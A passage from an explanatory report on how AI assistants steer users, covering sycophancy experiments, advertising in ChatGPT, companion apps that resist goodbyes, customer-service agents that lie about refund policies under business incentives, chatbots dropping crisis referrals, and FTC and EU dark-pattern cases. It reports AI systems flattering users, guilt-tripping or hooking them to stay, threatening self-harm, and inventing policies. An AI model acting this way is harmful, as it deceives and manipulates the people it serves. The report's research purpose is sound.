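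In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured both sycophancy and its effects. Cheng and colleagues (2026) added another experiment in the final version, published in *Science* under the same title. They focused on approval of the user's actions and self-image, which an assistant can give without agreeing with anything the user has written. For example, if a user writes that they think they did something wrong and the assistant answers that they did what was right for them, it both contradicts and flatters them.

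Researchers tested 11 language models on 11,587 prompts in which people asked for advice or described things they had done or planned to do. Overall, the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. Two thousand of the prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that the user behaved badly in all 2,000 cases, but the models sided with the user in 51% of them.

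Three experiments then tested how such replies affect readers. Participants rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table gives the difference in ratings between participants who received sycophantic replies and those who received replies disapproving of their actions.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
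|---|---|---|---|
| Read a reply about an imagined quarrel, in a warm or machine-like style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Read a reply about an imagined quarrel, supposedly from a person or from an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Discussed a real quarrel of their own in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the quarrel. Of those who had received disapproving replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones.

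The style of the reply made no significant difference to these judgements. A machine-like endorsement was about as effective as a warm one, so a filter that removed effusive language would not prevent the harm. Knowing that the reply came from an AI did not help either. People trusted it less than the same words attributed to a human, but it influenced them just as much.

Sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or that person's point of view. Flattery and omission may therefore work together, because it is hard to feel sorry for someone the reply leaves out.

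People rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. Some described the model as objective or fair. This is a problem for any developer who relies on users' ratings, as OpenAI did before it had to withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update.

Flattery was also hard to spot in the *AI Watchdog* study by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, where participants flagged 4% of the sycophantic replies as manipulative and went along with 77% of them.

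Nobody in the *Science* experiments received a neutral reply, which is an important gap. Some of the difference in the table may come from disapproving replies making people feel worse about themselves, rather than sycophantic replies making them feel better. Cheng and colleagues explain that readers often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. Their 2025 version describes how this can happen when a user gives their own view of a situation and asks what to do, and the assistant offers suggestions without questioning that view.

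It is also harder to tell who was right in the live chats than in the imagined quarrels. Many Reddit users had judged the imagined quarrels, but the real ones were deliberately ambiguous, and the researchers heard only one side. Some of those 800 people may have been right, in which case the sycophantic model happened to give them good advice.

Still, the live chats matter most for ordinary use, and they show a clear effect after one eight-turn conversation. Sycophancy is also avoidable in a helpful assistant. Stanford University (2026), where the researchers work, reports that they have reduced it by modifying models, and that even telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" makes it more critical.

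### Ordinary advice

People also follow advice from assistants that have no hidden aim. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked people whether they had followed any advice from the conversation.

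The trial eventually covered 6,474 people. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite its later figures, in which up to 79% followed the advice and more than 60% did so even when the stakes were high. The fullest account comes from an earlier version with 2,302 participants, in which 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. The control figure helps put the 75.6% in context, because a chat about hobbies also produces suggestions, and trying a new recipe counts as following one.

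None of this is evidence of manipulation. Participants had chosen the topic, knew they were talking to a language model, and had been told to treat its advice with caution. The model was not promoting a product. A check found potentially harmful advice in fewer than one in a thousand of its messages, and the researchers' software replaced those messages before anyone saw them.

Giving the model personal details about participants raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, perhaps because the advice fitted them better. The persuasive shopping assistant also personalised its replies, but to sell books that the software had picked at random. Personalisation can be part of ordinary good advice or of a slanted pitch.

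People are also at least somewhat critical of AI advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted an AI system's moral advice when it came with poor reasons. This is reassuring about clumsy manipulation, but less so about the laptop reply, where the reasons given were good and the problem was the ones left out.

The British trial shows how much influence an assistant has before anyone tries to misuse it. Luettgau and colleagues found no lasting improvement in well-being from the advice compared with chatting about hobbies, so the trial gives no sign that people follow advice because it works.

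### Advertising inside assistants

Advertising gives an AI company a financial interest in which laptop a user buys, whereas a company that earns its money from subscriptions has little reason to care. OpenAI launched ads in ChatGPT in February 2026 and wants them to cover more of its AI costs, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by late October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and ads were available in 89 countries.

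OpenAI's advertising business is growing quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), published at the end of August, put annualised advertising revenue at $1 billion. In early December, the company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put it at $3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). An annualised figure scales recent sales up to a full year, and this one followed the Cyber Monday shopping peak. Friar put the rate before the holidays at $2 billion.

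ChatGPT's ad system uses a language model to work out what a user wants over several messages (Osmundson, 2026, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*). It then runs an auction among advertisers and shows a sponsored placement. A user who describes their commute to get better advice about laptops therefore also helps select the ad.

This does not show that advertisers influence ChatGPT's own answers. OpenAI says a set of principles guides its advertising, and placing an ad beside an answer is different from slanting the answer. The book experiment suggests that this difference matters a great deal. Putting sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions, barely changed what people chose. The large effect appeared only when the model that wrote the advice was also tasked with selling.

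A company can profit from polite manipulation without telling its model to sell anything. Each conversation is a chance to show an ad, so a free user who keeps coming back is worth more than one who doesn't, and people are more willing to come back to a model that flatters them. Cheng and colleagues already thought developers had little reason to reduce sycophancy because it keeps people engaged, and with advertising, that engagement brings in revenue even from users who pay nothing.

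Companies also have a reason to hold back, because being found out could badly damage an assistant's reputation. When participants in the book experiment learned what had happened, some of those who had used an assistant lost interest in their books, while those who had used the search page hardly changed their minds. But this risk deters companies only if someone is likely to notice the steering, and most participants noticed nothing until the researchers told them.

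### Every answer has to select

A defender of these assistants could object that they have to select and frame information, like the surgeon quoting a survival rate. Nobody asking for a hotel in Rome wants a list of several thousand, and a description that emphasized nothing would be useless. If treating options unequally is manipulation, then every travel guide manipulates its readers.

Saying more about one product than another doesn't prove that an assistant is manipulating the user, since a good adviser will say more about the better laptop. The assistant should choose what to say based on the user's needs rather than someone else's interests, and testers can often check whether it does. If a tester changes only which product earns the operator a commission, and the assistant's favourite changes too, the user's needs can't be the reason.

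The book experiment was close to such a test, because the sponsored books were chosen at random. The models told to persuade praised whichever books were sponsored. Without that instruction, the same models described sponsored and unsponsored books almost identically on all seven of Salvi and colleagues' measures of language, so the lopsided descriptions were avoidable.

*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* lists several other studies that vary the interests more directly. Wu and colleagues test cases in which the user's interests conflict with an advertiser's, and Wadi and Ma change whom the shopping agent works for.

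Testing for flattery requires a different swap, since there may be no commission to move. A tester could describe the same quarrel twice, once as each person involved, and ask who was at fault. If the assistant takes the narrator's side both times, its answer depends on who is asking.

If switching the commission from one option to another changes the assistant's recommendation, then money influenced the answer, but the user wasn't necessarily harmed. When two hotels are equally good, letting the commission break the tie doesn't harm the guest. To find harm, the tester should make one option clearly better for the user and attach the commission to the other. An assistant that then recommends the branded hay fever tablet to someone who asked for the cheapest effective treatment has put the pharmacy's interests ahead of the user's.

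The method also misses any slant that comes from training data, which Werner and colleagues also raise as a possibility. A tester can check for this by swapping the brand names and leaving the specifications in place. If the assistant still recommends the Aster when each product is listed with the other's specifications, it is choosing by brand name.

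## Discouraging people from leaving, cancelling or seeking help

Someone comparing two hotels hasn't decided yet, so an assistant can slant the decision. Someone who writes "Please cancel my subscription" has already made up their mind, and a company that wants to keep them has to weaken their resolve or slow them down. Discouragement means lowering the chance that someone does what they came to do. Suppose a customer wants to file a complaint after a week without broadband. The company's assistant could discourage them in several ways:

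- Obstruction: it asks for the account number, then the dates, then the router's serial number, and never opens a complaint.
- Guilt: it replies that the engineers gave up their weekend to fix the fault.
- Curiosity hook: it writes, "Before you do that, there's something about your account you'll want to know," and waits.
- Sowing doubt: it mentions that complaints like this rarely lead to a refund.

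Sowing doubt is the hardest tactic to judge, because the same sentence can also be honest advice. The best experiments are on appeals to guilt and curiosity in companion apps.

### Saying goodbye to a companion app

In 2025, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues studied how these apps respond when a user says goodbye. HBS AI Institute's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026) summarises the work. Nearly a quarter of the users they examined on three apps announced that they were leaving instead of just closing the app, which gives the app a last chance to keep them.

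The researchers then audited six popular apps. They held 200 short conversations on each, sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" after the chatbot's fourth reply, and recorded the answer. Two people independently checked all 1,200 answers for emotional manipulation.

In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the answers were manipulative. The share was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental health and wellness, produced no manipulative answers. Including Flourish lowers the average to about 31%.

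The most common tactic was to complain that the user was leaving too soon, which appeared in 34% of the manipulative answers. Another 21% implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot. Curiosity hooks appeared in about 16%.

After four replies there was no long relationship to explain the clinging, so it is probably close to the apps' default behaviour. On three of the apps, however, the researchers talked to popular characters, and some of the clinging may come from how their creators wrote them.

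Flourish shows that a companion doesn't have to behave like this. Behavior also depends heavily on the underlying model. In the companion tests by Liao and colleagues, the average share of unsafe conversations, counting every kind of harm, ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 43.2% for Qwen3-32B.

### The mild hook held people longest

To test whether such replies keep people talking, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion running on GPT-4. The software then told participants to send a goodbye, and Jessie answered with one of six replies. Participants could leave at once by pressing a prominent button or continue for up to ten minutes.

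| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Further messages (average) | Further time (average) | Negative reactions among those who wrote again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral: wishes the user a calm day | 0.23 | 16 seconds | Not coded |
| Curiosity hook: wants to say "one more thing" first | 3.60 | 98 seconds | 4.1% |
| Coercion: grabs the user's arm and forbids them to go | 1.59 | 63 seconds | 32.6% |
| Pressure to respond: objects that it never got an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds | 10.9% |
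| Leaving too soon: they were just getting to know each other | 0.98 | 43 seconds | 6.4% |
| Emotional neglect: it exists only for the user and needs them | 0.93 | 42 seconds | 20.8% |

People who got the neutral goodbye wrote an average of 0.23 more messages, so at least three-quarters of them wrote nothing more. All five manipulative replies kept people longer, and the curiosity hook kept them longest.

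The last column matters most for polite manipulation. The researchers read 50 continued conversations for each manipulative reply and noted whether the participant pushed back. In about a third of the conversations with the coercive reply, participants objected with answers like "Are you threatening me?" Almost no one objected to the hook, and it kept people in the conversation over half a minute longer. A company that detected manipulation by searching for upset users would find the coercive reply but miss the hook, which was more effective.

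The percentages are rough, since 4.1% and 32.6% represent only about two and fifteen conversations. They also exclude people who pressed the button without saying anything, who may have been the most annoyed. But the gap is large, and the hook's advantage in number of messages and time spent comes from the full experiment.

All the coded participants who wrote back after the hook showed curiosity, typically by asking what Jessie wanted to say. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, those who received a hook rated their curiosity at about 68 out of 100, compared with about 51 after a neutral goodbye, but both groups rated their expected enjoyment of more conversation at about 57. The hook worked equally well after five minutes of chatting and after fifteen.

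Guilt explained none of the extra conversation in the first experiment, even after the reply in which Jessie claimed to need the user. Anger explained some of it, because people wrote back to object. Others were being polite. More than half of those who continued after Jessie's plea answered courteously, and one told Jessie, "You have been more than enough." Across the five manipulative replies, three-quarters of the people who kept writing repeated that they were leaving, so the replies mostly delayed people who still wanted to go.

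The delay was also short. The hook kept people about 80 seconds longer than the neutral goodbye, which would add up to roughly eight hours a year for someone who fell for it every day. Regular users might learn to ignore it. But these participants had no attachment to Jessie and said goodbye because the software told them to, so the results may not generalize well to someone trying to end a relationship of several months.

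### What it costs the company

In a later experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange between a user who was leaving and a companion from a fictional company. They rated on 100-point scales how likely they would be to stop using the app and to warn others about it.

The average intention to stop using the app was 46 after a neutral reply, 74 after the coercive reply and 70 after the plea. It was 43 after the curiosity hook, not significantly different from the neutral reply. Intentions to warn others followed the same pattern. Views on whether the company deserved to be sued did too, except after the reply pressing for an answer, which raised both intentions but did not significantly change these views.

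People recognised the hook as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye but didn't hold it against the company. Similarly, Luguri and Strahilevitz's mild sign-up designs angered people less than the aggressive ones.

These were stated intentions about an imaginary app, and real users who see the same hook every evening might tire of it. Encouragingly, the HBS AI Institute reports that curiosity is less likely to make people stay when they perceive a manipulative intention. Its announcement of a talk by De Freitas in August 2026 did not name a journal that had published the work.

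### Leaving after months

Guilt may affect people more once they are attached. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with AI companions between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories. Most used dedicated companion apps, but a few had formed the relationship with a general assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude.

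One woman had decided to delete her companion after an exam because she no longer needed its support. Its farewell made her "second-guess everything", though the relationship still ended. When a man told his companion that he was tired of studying, it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he then had to comfort it. Several participants described companions that ended every message with another question, so conversations never ended naturally.

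The worst case involved a woman who wanted to break up with a possessive AI companion. It begged her not to leave and threatened to kill itself, which frightened her enough to put her off trying another AI relationship. Another user had based the character on someone in a book who had a mental illness, so the threat may reflect the role as well as the app. A self-harm filter might catch such a message, but it would be much less likely to catch the remark about studying.

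Chen and Hiniker recruited partly by contacting people who had posted about their AI relationships, so their interviews can't show how common any of this is. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) measured how long real conversations continued after certain messages. The rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average after either side expressed romantic interest, and over 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. People already absorbed in a conversation may invite such messages, so these figures don't show that the messages kept them talking.

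Some apps put guilt-inducing language on a button, where it is easier to find. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots* describes a companion app called Cute AI that begs users to stay, then uses ordinary confirmshaming by offering them two options, "no problem" and "still leave cruelly". Joshi and colleagues, whose research the article covers, advise companies not to use simulated distress or guilt as a default response when someone tries to end a conversation.

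### Refunds, cancellations and complaints

Evidence on customer-service assistants is much thinner, and the best of it concerns lying. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 language models as service agents in eight areas, including retail and airline refunds, subscription cancellation and health-insurance claims. Each case gave the model a written policy and a customer's record. Before the conversation, the researchers asked the model neutrally what the customer was entitled to, and they scored it for deception only if it answered correctly, so they wouldn't mistake ignorance for a lie.

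The model then talked to a simulated customer. In one version, it had a private business objective that favoured denying the customer's request, but no instruction to deceive. In another, it was told to deny the request and give a false explanation.

When given only the business objective, the models lied in about a quarter of cases on average. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half, while GPT-5.5 never lied and Claude Opus 4.8 hardly ever did. When the models were explicitly told to deceive, the average rose to about 69%, but GPT-5.5 still never lied. A company's choice of model can therefore matter as much as its instructions.

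Most of the lies outside debt collection involved an invented policy, such as a rule that opened packages can't be returned. The great majority of lies about subscriptions combined false policies with coercion. Among the 11 models that lied most, about 18% of lies told under the business objective succeeded when the simulated customer started out wary, compared with 58% when the customer was trusting. Real customers may be more or less careful than the simulated one.

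A filter with access to the company's policies could catch many of these lies. But the benchmark would not flag an assistant that discouraged a customer with true statements, as the meditation app's assistant did. It therefore measures an extreme form of sowing doubt and leaves out most polite discouragement.

Nobody seems to have run an experiment that gives real customers different replies to a request to cancel, complain or claim a refund and counts how many go through with it. Satisfaction surveys can't replace one. *People ‘Hate’ AI Customer Service Chatbots* (Small, 2026) reports that the survey company Qualtrics found that nearly one in five people who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit, four times the rate for AI use in general. The figure doesn't show whether the chatbots discouraged people or misunderstood them.

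California's AB 1609 addresses one form of obstruction, customer-service chatbots that make it hard to reach a human agent. CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) lists the bill as enacted on 28 September. According to the law firm FKKS, a business with more than $500 million in annual revenue must let customers ask for a human agent on its website during business hours. It must then make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or schedule an appointment within one business day. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $5,000 per violation, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

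A guaranteed way to reach a human should help customers who are stuck with a chatbot that keeps asking questions. It will do less for customers the chatbot has already persuaded that their claim is hopeless, because they have no reason to ask for a human.

### Turning to friends and professionals

An assistant can make outside help seem unnecessary without arguing against it. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants wanted to go to a concert, but her parents disapproved. Her AI companion suggested that they might not understand how much it meant to her and promised to stay by her side even if others did not understand her. Another participant's companion encouraged her to go out and meet people, but added that "until then, you always have me." The advice was good, but she had told the researchers that the phrase "you have me" made the companion seem like a person to her.

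In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in which a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts. Every chatbot recommended outside help, such as a crisis line, nearly always in its first reply. The user then refused, for example by saying they would rather keep talking to the chatbot, and refused again each time the chatbot repeated its recommendation, up to ten times.

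The chatbots had been almost identical until then, but they differed greatly in how long they kept recommending outside help after a refusal. Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals, and Claude Opus 5.5 through 0.01. Eight of the 17 chatbots dropped the recommendation after a single refusal in at least half of their conversations. In all five cases where the researchers could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped sooner.

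Chatbots that gave up sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 accepted the user's refusal and said, "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." It also asked whether the user was safe, as the four Claude models did in nearly every reply at this stage. Gemini 3.7 Flash was persistent, but it asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the user changed the subject.

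Calling this discouragement would be unfair without more evidence. The user had refused, and a warm reply may keep a person in crisis talking when offering another phone number would drive them away. Nepal and colleagues tested what chatbots wrote, not whether anyone became less likely to call for help, and they used the models without the extra instructions and safeguards that a consumer app may add. They consider how much a chatbot should persist an open question.

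Only 2% of the chatbot replies that urged outside help asked what was stopping the user from seeking it. Someone who is afraid of the cost, or had a bad experience with a doctor, needs a different answer from someone who just wants company. Asking would respect the user's refusal while keeping outside help an option.

### When discouragement is fair

A good adviser would sometimes discourage a user. Three questions help to separate such advice from manipulation. Does the reply give the user the way to leave, cancel or get help that they asked for? How often has the assistant repeated its appeal? Are its reasons true and relevant to this user?

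If a user spends an hour describing how hopeless they feel and then writes that they are logging off, an assistant might reply, "Before you go, are you safe tonight?" and give the number of a crisis line. This reply also delays the user, and it begins almost exactly like Jessie's hook. But the question is direct, the user can answer it in one word and leave, and the assistant has a reason to ask because of what the user wrote. If the assistant added that it would be lonely without them, that part would be manipulative, because its supposed feelings have nothing to do with the user's safety.

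No fixed limit on repetition would work here. One reminder is enough for a loyalty card, but asking again about a user's safety is reasonable if they have said they intend to act on suicidal thoughts tonight. In the audit by Nepal and colleagues, chatbots were much more likely to return to the subject of outside help if the user had expressed an intention to act than if they had only expressed a wish to be dead.

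Discouragement needs to be defined carefully in such cases. The simulated user came to talk, and a chatbot that keeps recommending a crisis line makes that harder. Tarsney's standard of informed endorsement is more helpful here than the user's immediate wish, because many people in a crisis would later be glad that somebody had persisted.

A single, disclosed retention offer, like the streaming company's, is clearly acceptable if declining it leads straight to cancellation and the discount addresses the user's reason for leaving. Making a second offer after the user has refused the first is nagging.

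Honest advice that a claim will fail is harder to judge. Some claims are hopeless, and telling people so saves them time. The benchmark of service agents included 48 cases in which denying the request was correct, so that an honest refusal wouldn't count as a lie. An assistant with the policy and the customer's record can say which condition the claim fails to meet. It should still explain how to submit the claim or appeal, because the record may be wrong or the assistant may have misread it.

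The outcome of most real claims is uncertain, so a true statement about the odds can mislead. Suppose a passenger has a one-in-five chance of getting $300 from an airline. "Claims like yours usually fail" is accurate, but the claim is worth $60 on average, a good return for filling in a ten-minute form. An assistant that gives only the odds leaves out the amount at stake and the effort required, which the passenger also needs to decide whether to claim.

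Averaging the answers to these questions into a single score could let through the curiosity hook, the reply that held people longest. It passes two of the questions, because Jessie used it once and the button to leave was on the screen the whole time. It fails only the question about reasons, because it gives none and the user has to stay to find out whether there is one. A detector should therefore flag any reply that clearly fails even one question for closer review.

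## What US and EU enforcement cases treat as unlawful steering

Regulators have had to decide when a service that is slow to leave or a price that is hidden is illegal rather than merely annoying. Their cases provide tests that officials have applied to real products, and labelled examples of designs that a regulator has formally accused of deceiving or trapping people. Many of the best-documented cases come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency.

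### Deception and unfairness

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair and deceptive practices, which have separate tests. Deception requires a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and is material, according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026). A fact is material if it is likely to affect what people choose or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

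The phone comparison that left out the lower price could meet this test even though every sentence in it is true. A reasonable person who asked for low bills would assume the assistant had considered the price, and knowing the lower price would probably have changed their choice.

Courts look at the net impression, meaning what a reasonable person would take away from the whole message. The advocacy group Free Press (2026) cites *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* as an example in a comment to the FTC. The company mailed people small cheques that looked like refunds. Under the small print, cashing the cheque signed them up for internet access with a monthly charge. In 2006, a federal appeals court held that the mailing was deceptive even though the small print was accurate.

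A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. It can be unfair without misleading anyone. The meditation app's assistant, which answered a request to cancel with three reasons to stay, might fail this test. The injury would be another year's fee. But the company would argue that the user could have avoided the fee by asking again, and the outcome might depend on what happened when users asked again.

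In its 1980 statement on unfairness, the FTC said that a small harm to many people can be substantial but that emotional harm ordinarily is not enough. This makes the unfairness test a poor fit for companion apps. The curiosity hook kept people in the chat for about 80 extra seconds and cost them no money.

### Amazon Prime

Prime is Amazon's subscription for fast delivery, video and other services. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) alleges that Amazon enrolled millions of people in Prime without their consent and then obstructed those who tried to cancel.

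Many customers saw the offer for Amazon Prime on a page that interrupted their checkout. In 2018, the page had a large orange button that read "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping". Pressing it started a Prime trial that would renew automatically for a monthly fee. To decline, customers had to click a small blue link that read "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping". The price was in small print at the bottom of the page. Customers who pressed the orange button were enrolled even if they then abandoned the purchase.

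Another version preselected the delivery option that came with a Prime trial. The total on the final page left out the price of Prime, even for customers who had just been enrolled. People who wanted only Prime Video, a cheaper service, could also end up with full Prime, because choosing the cheaper plan meant noticing a grey "Change" box and going through another page.

According to the FTC, customers had to get through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options to cancel Amazon Prime, whereas joining took one or two clicks. Amazon called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about a long war. Customers first had to find it through the eleventh link in the third column of a menu. A button labelled "End Membership" only led to more pages. People who had joined on a Fire TV device could not cancel on it. Amazon used this process from 2016 until about April 2023, shortly before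 the FTC sued.

Anyone with an account could have collected the screenshots and click counts, but the evidence of what Amazon knew came from its own files. In a draft memo from late 2020, designers and researchers described techniques "designed to mislead or trick users". In another memo, "clarifying" the sign-up process was rejected because it would cause a "shock" to business performance. According to the complaint, executives discussed accidental sign-ups at a meeting in June 2019 and decided not to make changes that would reduce them. Amazon judged the department that ran Prime by the number of Prime subscribers, so a clearer sign-up page would have made the department look worse.

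The FTC sued under Section 5 and the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), which covers sales in which a company treats a customer's silence as agreement to keep paying. ROSCA sets requirements for disclosure, consent and cancellation, so the FTC can win by showing that a company skipped a required step. It doesn't have to show how many people the company misled.

The court ruled on only part of the FTC's case against Amazon. On 17 September 2025, the judge found that ROSCA applied to Prime and that Amazon had violated it at sign-up by taking customers' billing details before disclosing all the material terms. The parties settled eight days later. The *Stipulated Final Order* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington records that Amazon neither admits nor denies the remaining allegations. In a statement quoted in PBS's *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion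 to settle FTC allegations*, the company said it had "always followed the law". The court therefore never decided whether Prime's cancellation process, the best-known example of obstruction on the web, was unlawful.

Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and put $1.5 billion into a refund fund. The FTC estimates that the case affected 35 million people. The order also regulates the design in unusual detail:

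- The option to decline must be clear, and the order gives "no thanks, I don't want free shipping" as an example of forbidden wording.
- The button to join must mention Prime, as in "Join Prime".
- Sign-up pages must show the price and say that the subscription renews.
- Cancelling must not be difficult, costly, confusing or time-consuming, and customers must be able to cancel through the same medium they used to join.

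According to the law firm Proskauer, these terms will affect how Amazon operates for a decade, and the company must also keep detailed records of different versions.

The refund scheme had to identify people who had never wanted Prime. Since that is hard to establish years later, the order relied on how much they had used it. Customers who joined through one of the disputed pages and used no more than three Prime benefits in any 12-month period received up to $51 automatically. Others who had used no more than ten could file a claim confirming that they had joined by accident or had tried and failed to cancel. Usage is only a rough guide to what people wanted, since some people choose a gym membership and then never go. Regulators, too, have to infer a user's aims from incomplete evidence.

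People who had "inadvertently" accepted an offer to stay while trying to cancel could also file claims. Under the order, just giving a reason to keep the subscription counts as such an offer. An assistant that responds to a cancellation request by mentioning the user's 140-day streak is therefore making one, though the order applies only to Amazon and does not ban these offers.

### Epic Games

In December 2022, the FTC announced a complaint accusing Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, of unfair practices. It alleged that confusing and inconsistent buttons led players to buy things by accident. A player could be charged for pressing a button to wake the game from sleep mode, or for pressing the button next to the one that previewed an item. Until 2018, children could also buy the game's currency without a parent's approval. Epic also locked the accounts of some customers who disputed charges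 with their card companies, cutting them off from everything they had paid for.

The injury was substantial. The FTC put the unauthorised charges at hundreds of millions of dollars. Players could not reasonably avoid a charge they did not know they were about to trigger. One-button buying has the benefit of saving time, but a confirmation step would have taken players who wanted an item only a moment.

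The FTC relied on more than a million user complaints and on warnings from Epic's employees. It also alleged that the company used internal tests to make the cancel and refund features harder to find. Companies normally test designs to make features easier to use, so keeping a version that tests showed was harder to use is strong evidence of intent.

Epic agreed to pay $245 million for refunds, separately from a $275 million penalty over children's privacy. The FTC made the refund order final in March 2023. It prohibits Epic from charging people through dark patterns or without their affirmative consent, and from locking people out for disputing a charge.

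This case is most relevant to assistants that can spend money. If a user asks a shopping assistant to "show me the blue one" and the assistant orders it, its reply may still be polite. To catch the problem, a filter that reads only the reply would have to notice that the user never agreed to buy anything. The hotel assistant that added breakfast before asking "Shall I confirm?" is a milder case, because the user can still object.

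### Credit Karma

Credit Karma shows people their credit scores for free and earns money by recommending credit cards and loans. According to the FTC's 2022 complaint, from February 2018 to April 2021 the company told users that they were "pre-approved" for offers or had 90% odds of approval. For many of these offers, lenders turned down almost a third of the people who applied. Those applicants lost time, and the lender's credit check could lower their scores.

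The Credit Karma case is the closest of the three to a chatbot's advice, because the company steered users with its wording. It compared phrasings in A/B tests, the same kind of randomised comparison that researchers use to measure dark patterns, but run on its own customers. People were more likely to click on an offer when it said "pre-approved" than when it said they had "excellent" odds. The FTC alleged that the company knew the "pre-approved" claim gave users a false sense of certainty.

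The refusals show that the "pre-approved" claim was misleading, and the A/B tests show that it was material because it changed what people did. Neither would have been enough alone to establish deception. The claim might have attracted more clicks because it was accurate and useful, and a misleading word that nobody noticed would not have been material.

The company agreed to pay $3 million and to stop misrepresenting whether people were approved or how likely approval was. The order, finalized in January 2023, also requires it to keep records of its research on users, including A/B tests. A future investigator could therefore see which wordings the company had tried and what effect each had.

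A bank's assistant could do something similar by telling a user that a card "looks like a great match for you" when the bank knows many such users will be refused. If users took this to mean that the bank had checked their chances of approval, the net impression would be false. But "great match" is vaguer than "pre-approved", and a court might dismiss it as ordinary sales talk.

### The click-to-cancel rule

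In 2024, the FTC adopted a rule that would have required companies to make cancelling at least as easy as signing up for almost every kind of subscription. Companies would also have had to disclose the main terms before taking billing details and obtain informed consent before charging (AGG, *FTC Negative Option Rulemaking Resumes in 2026*, 2026). They could not have made people talk to a chatbot to cancel unless those people had talked to one to sign up.

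The rule is not in effect. A federal appeals court struck down all of it in July 2025 because the FTC had skipped a preliminary analysis that the law requires for rules with large economic effects. The court did not decide whether requiring easy cancellation was reasonable.

In February 2026, the FTC restored the older, narrower version of the rule (Subscription Insider, *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Click-to-Cancel Vacatur*, 2026). In March, it issued an early notice to restart rulemaking and sought comment on whether to amend that version (Gibson Dunn, *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Eighth Circuit Vacatur*, 2026). Comments closed on 13 April. The agency continues to bring cases under Section 5 and ROSCA (Jones Day, *FTC Revives Click-to-Cancel Rule*, 2026).

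ROSCA already requires companies to offer a simple way to stop recurring charges, but "simple" is easier to dispute than a requirement that cancelling be as easy as signing up. A company could argue that cancelling is simple even if a chatbot asks three questions first, but it would struggle to argue that this is as easy as a one-click sign-up.

### The Digital Services Act and the X decision

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The article lists three practices on which the European Commission may issue guidance: making some choices more prominent, asking again after the user has chosen, and making it harder to leave a service than to join.

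Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies only to online platforms, which store content from their users and spread it to the public, as social networks and marketplaces do. An assistant that answers one person in private does not obviously fit that definition. Most small companies are exempt. The article also does not apply to practices already covered by EU law on unfair commercial practices or data protection, which excludes much of the steering used to sell things.

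The Commission first found a breach of Article 25 in December 2025, in a decision against the social network X. A blue checkmark had once meant that the company had confirmed who was behind a notable account. X began selling checkmarks to anyone, still under the label "verified", without meaningfully checking identities. The Commission concluded that this deceived users about which accounts were authentic. It fined X €120 million for this and two other breaches, which concerned its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. It also gave X 60 working days to say how it would fix the checkmark.

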